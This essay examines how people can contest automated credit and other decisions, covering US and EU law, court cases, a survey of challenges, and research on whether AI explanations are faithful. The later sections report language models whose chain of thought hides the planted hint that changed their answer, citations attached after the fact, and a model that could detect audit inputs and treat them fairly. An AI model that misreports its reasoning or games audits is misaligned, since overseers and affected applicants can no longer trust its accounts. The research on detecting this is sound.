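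The objection doesn't affect the first example, because a lender that writes "income" when the model used the applicant's profession has given the wrong factor. Using a sample form doesn't excuse that. "Purchasing history" is accurate but broad, and Regulation B is less clear about how narrow an accurate reason has to be. The bank-references example supports giving a more precise reason but doesn't establish that a lender must name the type of shop.

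### What still binds American lenders

The CFPB withdrew the 2023 circular on 12 May 2025, along with its 2022 circular on complex models, according to its list in *Withdrawn Guidance*. The page that held the 2023 text now carries only a notice that the CFPB has archived the content.

The CFPB withdrew this document along with 66 others, for reasons that had little to do with whether it was right. The withdrawal was not necessarily final, because the CFPB was still reviewing its guidance, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). Mondaq's *CFPB Rescinds 67 Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the agency's acting director, Russell Vought, as wanting to reissue lawful guidance only if it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out in *Federal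 Agency Interpretation* that the CFPB did not question the content of any of the documents in its notice.

Lenders' legal duties did not depend on the circular, which was a policy statement for the agencies that enforce the law. The CFPB wrote in it that it imposed no legal requirements on anyone else. The ban on ticking the closest box is in Regulation B itself, in the appendix of sample forms. The duty to disclose an unintuitive factor comes from the official commentary on the regulation. Carter's lawyer could still argue everything in the circular from those texts, but she couldn't present the examples about professions and shopping as the CFPB's current view.

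The CFPB has since rewritten other parts of Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* and the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) each list three major changes, none of them to the rules on reasons for refusal. But one change does affect what an applicant can do with a reason, because the CFPB now holds that ECOA does not cover *disparate impact*, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group. Suppose a notice accurately states that the lender marked an applicant down for her profession, and most people in that profession are women. She would know what to object to, but the agency no longer accepts that the disproportionate effect on women alone could violate ECOA.

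The guidance withdrawn in 2025 also included documents closer to Carter's problem, one on companies that match records to people by name alone and another on how thoroughly companies must investigate disputes. The FCRA still applies, so Carter still has the right to dispute the entry.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Europe, the rules come from data protection law rather than credit law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) gives her the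 right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman, known as CK, a contract at €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm replied that this was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the firm in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already told CK enough, even though the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

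The firm had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. Yet the assessment behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that to resolve this contradiction, she would need the data used about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check these, the firm would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

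The Court of Justice held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that she could contest the decision. The firm had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her personal data it had used. The complexity of its methods did not excuse it from this duty.

The Court suggested that the firm might tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. A complex formula would not be enough, because few people could understand it, and a detailed account of every step in the calculation would not be enough either. A counterfactual explanation about income could satisfy a court without helping Carter find the error.

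The GDPR partly makes up for this by giving people a separate right to a copy of their personal data. The Court distinguished the two rights and held that people can use this one to check that their data are correct. With a copy of her record, Carter could see both missed payments.

The Court of Justice did less to help CK check the explanation itself. The Vienna court had asked whether she must receive enough information to verify that the decision rested on what the firm told her. The Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's list. It required the firm to explain truthfully why the two assessments differed, but CK might be unable to tell whether the firm had done so.

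The ruling on trade secrets offers a partial solution. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. A judge with enough time and expertise could then compare the formula with the explanation CK received.

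The judgment came more than five years after CK first won in court. The dispute was only about what the firm had to tell her, and the courts had not considered whether the refusal was a mistake.

### How far the European rights reach

Freiesleben and colleagues think several kinds of evidence can overturn a decision, and they say EU law arguably already entitles people to all of them. They read the right to express a point of view as including a right to submit evidence that the model did not use. They also think the right to an explanation covers anything that helps a person understand the decision, including a way to test how different inputs would change it and information about whether equally good models would produce different decisions. For access to the data on file, they cite Recital 71 in the GDPR's introductory text, which calls for measures to correct inaccurate data and minimise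 errors.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* directly supports their position on the data on file. Their reading of the right to express a point of view is also plausible, though a lender could listen to Carter's evidence about her rent and still refuse her.

A right to what-if access is harder to find in the law. The Court accepted that a company could explain a decision by describing the effect of different data, but the company could choose the example. A right to know about other models seems weaker still. CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure that the firm *actually applied*, and the alternative models that Carter's lender could have trained played no part in her refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues could appeal to the duty to minimise errors, but a lender might reduce its errors by comparing many models and still have no obligation to tell applicants about the comparison.

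Article 22 also applies only to fully automated decisions, so a lender might try to avoid it by having a loan officer sign each refusal. The Court made this harder in an earlier judgment, *SCHUFA* (2023), by holding that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. Article 86 covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Someone who believes such a decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right. Amendments have postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027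 or August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It's arguable whether the delay also applies to Article 86, which is in a different part of the Act from most of those duties but depends on the same category of systems.

### A prisoner and a group of teachers

American courts have reached different results when people challenged scores they could not recompute. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis appealed his six-year prison sentence in Wisconsin. The sentencing judge had seen a report in which COMPAS, the risk tool in Zhou and Joachims's experiment, rated Loomis high risk. The company behind COMPAS treated the weights it gave to factors as a trade secret.

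The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and criminal record his scores were based on, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges about the tool's limitations, including the secrecy of its weights.

Stewart presents *Loomis* as a case the defendant lost because he could not verify his score or compare his treatment with that of similar defendants. This fairly describes Loomis's position on the weights but leaves out his access to the inputs. Such access would have been enough for Carter to find her error. It was of little use to Loomis, who objected to how the tool used facts about him, including his sex, rather than to the facts themselves.

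Teachers in Houston did better in court in 2017. Their school district evaluated them partly with a statistical estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score. The software company SAS calculated the scores and kept its method secret.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge rejected most of the teachers' claims but let one go to trial. The teachers claimed that the district had denied them due process because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district did not verify the scores, and it would not correct an individual teacher's score because that would have meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could have changed other teachers' scores. The judge did not suggest that SAS had to reveal its secrets. The district could instead stop using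 secret scores to dismiss teachers, which it agreed to do in a settlement.

Loomis could see his inputs, and the court treated his score as one consideration among several. The Houston teachers could not reproduce scores that might decide whether they kept their jobs. Neither case would be much of a precedent for Carter, because the constitutional right to due process binds public bodies and her lender is a private company.

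### Stewart's survey of 168 cases

Stewart collected cases like these to find out what distinguishes successful challenges from unsuccessful ones. He begins with five ways in which a challenge can fail:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | An applicant is rejected without a reason | A duty to explain |
| Explanation without evidence | An applicant can't verify "insufficient credit history" | Access to evidence |
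| Evidence without a forum | A platform removes a post and offers no appeal | A duty to hear appeals |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can decide however they like | Published standards and precedents |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on file | A duty to correct |

Stewart argues that laws and researchers have concentrated on opacity and neglected the other failures. This seems too harsh on the FCRA, which has let Americans dispute errors in their credit files for decades, but it describes Regulation B well. Even if Carter's lender replaced "insufficient credit history" with an accurate phrase, she would still need the record behind it.

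The survey covers cases from 2012 to 2025 in employment, housing, healthcare, credit, criminal justice, public benefits and online platforms. Stewart found them in legal databases, regulators' announcements, journalism and academic work. He recorded whether the people bringing each case had access to evidence about the system, and whether they won. A win could be a judgment, a court order, a regulator's finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

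| Access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Success in resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with full or partial access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, compared with 1 of 11 for those without access. In that one win, California restored benefits to people it had locked out during a fraud crackdown, after a public outcry rather than a successful legal argument.

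Stewart also graded the explanations that organisations had given. When challengers had evidence, they won about 94% of the time, whether the explanation was detailed or absent. Challengers lost all four cases in which they had a detailed explanation but no evidence. He concludes that evidence matters far more than explanation, because evidence lets people verify the inputs, compare their treatment with others', and test how the system responds to changes.

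He gives legal immunity as the reason for the six losses with full access. All six were against online platforms, and he cites Section 230, an American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. He infers from this that a challenger has to obtain evidence and also have a claim that the law recognises.

### Why the success rates are unreliable

Stewart acknowledges that the gap between 93% and 9% almost certainly reflects which cases ended up in each group, so he calls the finding diagnostic rather than causal. Lawyers turn down clients whose claims they can't prove, and people who obtain evidence and find nothing wrong may drop the matter. Judges may be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Government agencies can demand evidence and choose which cases to bring, and in Stewart's data they always had access to it.

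The way Stewart gathered cases makes the problem worse. He selected settlements above $50,000, consent decrees and formal findings from regulators' enforcement actions, and most of these meet his definition of a win. An investigation that a regulator quietly closed would rarely appear. But the survey includes two complaints to the Federal Trade Commission, about HireVue and Airbnb, on which the agency took no action, and Stewart counts both as losses without access. His comparison therefore sets regulators' successes, as cases with access, against complaints that regulators didn't act on, as cases without it.

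Part of the result follows from how he defined partial access. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50. If they could only claim that the system was biased, he recorded no access. But a person who can state exactly what a system did wrong already has a much better case than one who can't, so some of the difference in success may only show that precise claims do better than vague ones. More than half of the wins in the access group come from cases with partial access.

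Several individual codings are also doubtful. Stewart records that CK had full access to evidence and won. She did win an important ruling, but according to the judgment, the firm had still not given her the explanation she sought. *Gonzalez v. Google* and *Twitter v. Taamneh*, two of the six platform cases, reached the US Supreme Court on motions to dismiss, before the plaintiffs had any right to demand internal documents, so it is hard to see how they had full access. The Supreme Court also decided *Taamneh* on the scope of an anti-terrorism law, not on Section 230.

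Other losses had little to do with evidence. In three of the cases without access, drivers for Uber or Lyft lost because their contracts required private arbitration, so in Stewart's terms they lacked a forum.

Many of the wins are also unlike Carter's situation because nobody in them was trying to reverse an automated decision about herself. They include a $25 million settlement with Grubhub over hidden fees, an action against DoNotPay for false advertising about its "robot lawyer", and a $650 million settlement with Facebook for using facial recognition without consent. A better comparison is the group of people who had a private lawyer or represented themselves. Leaving out the platform cases, those with access won 17 of 17, while those without it won 1 of 8 according to the main text, or 1 of 9 according to an appendix.

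The figures disagree in other places too. Stewart reports that without the platform cases, people with full access won 97% of the time, or 45 of 46. But his results table has 45 wins and six losses, all six against platforms, which leaves 45 wins in 45 cases once those are excluded. He names three other cases that people lost despite having access, against Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, but his list of cases records no access in any of them. Counting from that list gives 94 wins in 101 resolved cases with access and 1 in 14 without.

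These discrepancies hardly change the percentages, but they raise doubts about the coding, all of which Stewart did himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he agreed with his earlier judgement on access in 47. This shows that he applied his rules consistently, but it doesn't show that another researcher would have coded the cases the same way.

The comparison of explanations is also weak because challengers with evidence won so often that a better explanation could hardly have improved their chances. The four people who lost despite having a detailed explanation are more informative, but four cases can't support a general rule, especially when they may have lost for reasons as varied as those in the rest of the group.

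Stewart bases his proposal for a right to evidence partly on the success rates, but he also argues that it is unfair for someone to lose because she can't obtain the evidence, before anyone has asked whether it supports her. This second argument doesn't depend on the survey. The Houston case isn't in his list, but it illustrates the argument better than most of the cases that are. The district was prepared to dismiss teachers over scores that neither side could verify, so nobody involved could have told whether a low score reflected bad teaching or a calculation error.

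## Tests of the explanation itself: is it true to the model, and does it expose errors?

CK could do little to test Dun & Bradstreet's explanation, but researchers with access to a model can change its input and see whether the explanation changes as it should. Most recent tests of this kind use language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write reasons for their answers in ordinary sentences.

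*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness to the model from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent) and its usefulness (whether it helps them do something, such as make a better decision). A plausible explanation can be badly unfaithful, so readers' approval is little evidence that it is true to the model.

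### Planted hints

A language model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before its answer, and developers train reasoning models to write a lot of it. To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question. If it answers A, they ask again with a hint that the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought would mention that. If the model argues for B without mentioning the hint, its reasoning is a rationalisation.

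Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's reasoning could leave out what had changed its answer, and Chen and colleagues found the same problem in 2025. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested reasoning models with hints, which typically changed between 10% and 30% of their answers. Most of these changes made the answers worse, because the models usually answered correctly without a hint. The percentages measure how often a hint changes an answer, not how often the model's reasoning leaves the hint out.

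Models also change about 1% to 5% of their answers by chance. This matters most for weak hints. If ten answers in 100 change when a hint is added, and chance alone would have changed five, explanations that don't mention the hint may still be accurate in up to five of those ten cases.

The result also depends on what counts as an admission. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) requires the model to acknowledge that it used the hint to choose or change its answer, not merely to mention the hint. Chen and colleagues found that models more readily admitted to using direct suggestions, such as a professor's opinion, than less obvious hints, such as a block of data above the question with the answer in one of its fields. This is a bad sign for decisions about people, where an improper influence is more likely to be a field in the record than somebody's stated opinion.

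A hint may also affect the answer without producing any single sentence that a reader could object to. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several possibilities, including that the hint might produce one blatantly illogical step, or that it might slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. Researchers can distinguish between these by restarting the model many times from different points in its reasoning and seeing how the final answers change.

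*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a related test on 100 questions. The model switched to the hinted answer on 58, had already given that answer without the hint on 37, and did not follow the hint on five. With the hint present, far fewer reasoning steps affected the answer. This was true even on the 37 questions where the answer stayed the same, so checking only for changed answers would have missed it.

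Failing the hint test shows that a model's explanation is unfaithful, but an explanation that passes may still omit influences other than the one the researchers planted.

### Attributions that disagree

Credit-scoring models usually don't write out their reasoning, so lenders may rely on feature attributions such as LIME and SHAP. Among the attribution methods Sun describes, some delete or mask one input at a time and measure the change in output, while SHAP averages an input's effect over many combinations of inputs.

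These methods can disagree even when each works as intended. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has either two missed payments or a low income, and an applicant has both. Deleting either fact alone changes nothing, because the other is enough, so the first method gives neither any weight. SHAP averages over both orders in which the two facts could be added. Whichever is added first causes the refusal, so each gets half of the attribution.

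The lender can also influence the explanation through its choice of reference group. In a linear model with independent inputs, SHAP calculates the attribution for income by multiplying the model's weight on income by the difference between the applicant's income and the reference group's average. If the reference group is all applicants and she earns their average of $30,000, her attribution for income is zero. If it is approved applicants, who earn $50,000 on average, income may become the main reason for her refusal. A lender that wanted to keep income out of the explanation could choose all applicants as the reference group, and the calculation would still be correct.

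Some of the altered applicants that LIME tests, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, look unlike any real person. A dishonest developer could even build a model that detects these applicants and treats them fairly while discriminating against real ones. Stewart worries about the same kind of cheating in his proposed test systems.

### Citations that support a claim and citations the model used

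Many AI systems search for documents, write an answer and attach citations to it. This resembles evidence surfacing, because a reader can open a cited source and check whether it supports the claim. But she can't see whether the model used the source to write the answer.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. If a model wrote from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and only then looked for a document that agrees, the citation would be correct but unfaithful.

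A correct citation is enough for someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany, but someone contesting a decision also needs to know whether the cited evidence led to it. A notice might cite a page of Carter's credit report that lists a missed payment, although the system refused her because of her postcode. She could confirm the missed payment and still not know to contest the use of her postcode.

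Language models often cite pages that don't support their claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested research reports that 14 language models wrote from web searches. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported the specific claim only 39% to 77% of the time, depending on the model.

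As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. A long list of sources is therefore poor evidence that a report is reliable.

These figures are probably rough. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, used an AI judge and checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. They also assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covered every uncited sentence before it, so a passing comment by the model could count as a failed citation. They describe a set of 130 queries, but their reported success rates are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests each model may have answered only 30.

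*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 biomedical citations, all of which pointed to sources that exist. An AI judge found that 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% partly supported it and 15.9% did not support it. A second AI judge put the last figure at 10.6%. The paper found no detectable link between a wrong citation and whether the rest of the answer was well grounded, so a reader can't infer from a good answer that its citations are sound.

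*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports an older, somewhat better result. In 2025, Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search lacked support in their cited sources. The three studies used different questions and standards of support, so they don't show whether citations are improving.

A citation can also be missing. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran 1,000 prompts through models from the same companies. The citation directly after a claim was the most common source of support, at 30% to 46%. On three of the platforms, between 14% and 53% of all claims had support only in pages that the system found but did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in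 anything it retrieved, and these claims were also the least accurate.

When an uncited page supports a claim, the system had evidence it could have shown the reader but didn't. This doesn't prove that the model used the page, since it may have learned the same fact in training.

### Testing whether the model used its source

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested more directly whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, uses the sources it cites. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They copied four words of this answer onto the end of an unrelated plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still among its sources.

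On three sets of questions with passages from Wikipedia, 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cited claims moved to the planted passage. The total was 145 of 1,123 claims, or about one in eight. On a fourth set, with passages from other websites, the rate was 2.9%.

Khan and Bhuyan also worked out how often the model would have cited the same passage without the planted words. For these results the rate is zero, because removing the four words restores the original prompt, and the model hadn't cited that passage for that claim. In another version of the test, they planted the words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the passage again 79% to 90% of the time, but these high rates don't show that the planted words had any effect, because the model had always cited the passage before they were added.

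Wallat and colleagues used an earlier version of this test and reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Their study used a much larger model, had no such control, and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Khan and Bhuyan found that the chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. For these reasons, the 57% figure should not be quoted as a general rate.

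The newer figures also warrant caution. Khan and Bhuyan concede that once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model that cites it might be following its instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check any cases by hand to see how often this happened. The test can also miss unfaithful citations. A model that answered from what it learned about Heath Ledger in training, but cited the right article both times, would pass without having used the article.

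Some evidence from inside a model points the same way. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who found that a model's decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

Rewarding a model for correct answers during training doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three versions of the model that other developers had trained further in this way. None followed the planted words measurably less often, and one followed them slightly more often on one set of questions. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement.

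### Measuring whether an explanation exposes errors

Even a perfectly faithful explanation might not expose the error in Carter's file. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures *error verifiability* rather than faithfulness. The paper uses the term for how much a model's justification helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

Their measure uses two judgements of each answer. A rater sees the question and the model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right. A rater also judges it after reading the model's justification. Zhu and colleagues sort the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer is actually right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. For each cell, they calculate the share of answers that the rater judges correctly with the justification. The final score, v_bal, is the plain average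 of the four:

v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

The abbreviations are the usual ones for correct and mistaken test results. FP, for example, stands for false positive, here a wrong answer that the rater accepted without seeing the justification.

In this invented example, a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. The last two columns show how many answers in each cell a rater judges correctly after reading one of two kinds of justification.

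| Cell | Model's answer | Judgement without justification | Answers | Correct with a persuasive justification | Correct with a revealing justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accept | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| TN | Wrong | Reject | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| FN | Right | Reject | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| TP | Right | Accept | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Total | | | 100 | 90 | 89 |

The persuasive justification makes the rater accept everything, so the rater catches no errors. This gives 90% accuracy only because the model is usually right. Its v_bal is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.50, the same as random guessing. The revealing justification gives slightly lower accuracy, but its v_bal is (0.50 + 1 + 0.60 + 0.95) / 4, or about 0.76.

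A generic explanation that leaves all of the rater's earlier judgements unchanged also scores 0.50, because the cells score 0, 1, 0 and 1.

The drawback of equal weights is that a few answers can have a large effect on the score. In this example, the four answers in the TN cell count as much as the 80 in the TP cell, so one more mistake in the TN cell would lower the score by about 0.06.

### What Zhu and colleagues found

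They first tested 19 university students on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. Each student judged eight answers with a justification and eight others without one. Accuracy was 0.836 without justifications and 0.809 with them. The difference, about four judgements out of 152, is too small to show that the justifications did harm. But they weren't much help to these students, who had passed a placement test and could often work out the answer themselves.

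Justifications may help weaker readers more. Three AI models that had to judge the same answers immediately were right 55% of the time without a justification and 85% of the time with one. When they could reason first, they reached 85% without a justification.

Zhu and colleagues used these three AI models as raters in the rest of the study. The models' agreement with the students was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The abstract calls this high agreement, which seems generous.

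They then followed two small models through their training. One stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of responses to write more like the preferred one. On a set of school arithmetic problems, this stage lowered the FP score of Tulu3.1-8B from 0.717 to 0.602. This means that when raters would have accepted a wrong answer without the justification, reading it exposed the error less often than before this stage. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made the reasoning behind wrong answers more fluent and so more convincing.

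The overall v_bal fell at this stage only on the arithmetic problems, and rose on the three other sets of questions for both models. From the first version to the last, v_bal rose by 0.05 to 0.13 in all eight comparisons in Zhu and colleagues' tables, although they write that verifiability changed little over the whole course of training. Most of the gain in v_bal came from right answers. In all eight comparisons, raters became less likely to keep rejecting a wrong answer that they would have rejected without the justification.

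More accurate models often had a lower v_bal. On the arithmetic problems, Llama3.1-8B answered 78% correctly and had a v_bal of 0.80, while DeepSeek-V3 answered 96% correctly and had a v_bal of 0.57. One exception was Llama4-Maverick, which answered 90% of the competition problems correctly and also had the highest v_bal on them, at 0.83.

Better models may seem to write more misleading justifications because their mistakes fall on harder questions. When a model is right 96% of the time, small AI raters are more likely to be fooled on the questions it gets wrong, whatever the justification contains. The same applies to preference optimisation, which raised Tulu's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 66% to 82% and probably left mistakes that were harder to spot. Sorting answers by whether the rater judged them correctly without help removes only some of this difference. Zhu and colleagues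 say that comparing identical justifications across models would help to separate the effects.

### Rewriting justifications to show errors

Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the justifications without changing the answers. Using numbered steps, a formal style or more concise wording lowered v_bal for all three models on the arithmetic problems, by as much as 0.08, and had mixed effects elsewhere. Making only the least confident responses sound uncertain worked no better than doing so for all of them, because the models' confidence was often a poor guide to whether their answers were wrong.

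Two other methods did better:

| Method | How it works | Change in v_bal |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect-and-rephrase | A model compares the response with other responses to the same question, then rewrites the justification to show where they disagree | +0.024 to +0.083 on mathematics |
| Oracle-rephrase | A stronger model checks each factual claim, and the rewritten justification includes a visible note beside any doubtful one | +0.026 to +0.086 on factual questions |

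The first method did not reliably help with factual questions and lowered one score by 0.069. The second method's largest gain came from a model whose wrong answers had often fooled the raters. With the added notes, the raters caught 51% of these errors, up from 29%.

Both methods bring in information from outside the original justification, just as a notice showing Carter her payment record would. The oracle method is less practical than its gains suggest, since anyone with a stronger model could use that model to answer the question directly.

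All of this evidence comes from seven language models answering benchmark questions in mathematics and general knowledge, with AI raters for everything except the small student test. Developers have since released stronger models. v_bal is also hard to apply to lending because it requires someone to know which answers are right, and nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could instead plant known errors, such as a stranger's missed payment, in test files and measure whether its notices helped people find them.

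### Whether an explanation is specific to its case

None of these tests directly measures how specific an explanation is to its case. A generic explanation tends to score badly on v_bal, but so does a detailed, misleading one.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares a model's reasoning on the same question under two conditions, which sometimes led it to opposite answers. The comparison leaves out the parts where the model stated what its answer rested on. Pieces of reasoning for opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as pieces for the same answer. Only GPT-4o's reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed.

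Some similarity is natural, because two discussions of the same question will mention many of the same facts. Still, the result suggests that much of the reasoning would have fitted either answer, like the statements about criminal defendants that Zhou and Joachims's program found.

This tests whether an explanation is specific to the answer, whereas Carter complains that her notice could have gone to anybody. A lender could measure how generic the notice is by counting how many other refused applicants each stated reason would fit equally well.

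## Experiments with people who check AI output

An explanation that helps an AI rater spot a mistake may not help a loan officer. Researchers show people an AI system's advice, make sure that some of it is wrong, and record how often people accept it. By 2023, researchers had published dozens of these experiments, and the results seemed to conflict. To account for these results, Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets her check whether the AI's answer is right.

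### Checking a maze and checking a loan

In the main example, an AI system says there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. The person accepts the answer if the path works and searches for one herself if it doesn't. This way, she and the AI can do better together than either would alone, which researchers call *complementary performance*.

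A person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone, even if the AI is usually wrong. Fok and Weld imagine a person who sorts images correctly 80% of the time, with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she uses its answer in those cases and her own judgement in the rest. Her accuracy rises to 82% (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

Even with a maze, a person who is shown a path can easily confirm that it leads out, but if it runs into a wall, there might still be another way out. If the question is which of three exits is closest, seeing the path to one exit hardly helps. Fok and Weld conjecture that the person would need to see the shortest path to each.

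A feature attribution is much less useful than a path through a maze, because it describes only how the model reached its answer, and a model can reach a wrong answer for a sensible reason. It can also reach a right answer for a bad reason, so a reviewer who notices the flaw still has to make the decision from scratch. No explanation can verify a prediction that Carter won't repay, because nobody knows yet whether she will. But a reviewer can check whether both missed payments on her file are hers, much as they could check a path through the maze.

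Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 published results:

| Did the explanation allow checking? | Results | Complementary performance? |
|---|---|---|
| No | 21 | No |
| No | 3 | Yes, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence |
| Yes | 5 | Yes |

Two of the three results in the middle row come from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Fok and Weld (2020). Earlier experiments found that explanations helped only when the AI was more accurate than both the people and the best team, and people can then improve just by deferring to the AI. Bansal and colleagues instead used an AI about as accurate as their participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

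The table's perfect fit with the theory is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew how the experiments had come out when they decided which explanations allowed checking. In two of the experiments, people answered multiple-choice questions about long texts and were given written arguments for an answer. Fok and Weld classed one as checkable and the other as not, and the main difference they list is that the checkable one was interactive. The five successes also all involved mazes or questions with a definite answer. None involved a prediction about a person, although the failures include experiments on lending, fraud and reoffending.

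Fok and Weld also conclude that faithfulness matters much less than verifiability in a single decision. If someone guesses the answer to a puzzle and then writes a proof, a reader can still check the proof even though it had nothing to do with the guess. A checkable explanation is enough for a reviewer who only has to decide whether the output is right, but Carter also needs to know what the refusal was based on.

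### Appropriate reliance

Researchers often say that explanations should produce *appropriate reliance*, which usually means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong:

| | Reviewer accepts the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

An explanation that only makes people more trusting moves cases from the right-hand column to the left in both rows. Overall accuracy can hide this shift, a problem v_bal was designed to avoid, so experiments need to report the rows separately.

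Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by how each case turns out. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI recommends approving both, but only one of them repays. According to the table, the loan officer should have accepted one recommendation and rejected the other, though she had no way to tell the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would rather judge her strategy, which they define as appropriate reliance if she follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would.

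This is fairer to the officer but could be worse for Carter. If the model is right about 95 applicants in 100 and the officer about 80, following the model every time seems sensible, but the officer would then never catch any of its five mistakes. Fok and Weld acknowledge that a policy based only on past performance can't produce complementary performance. To do better than the model, the officer has to use something about the particular case, such as a date of birth that doesn't match.

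Experiments can partly avoid the problem by using questions with settled answers, but such questions are easier to check than most decisions about people.

### Evidence one click away

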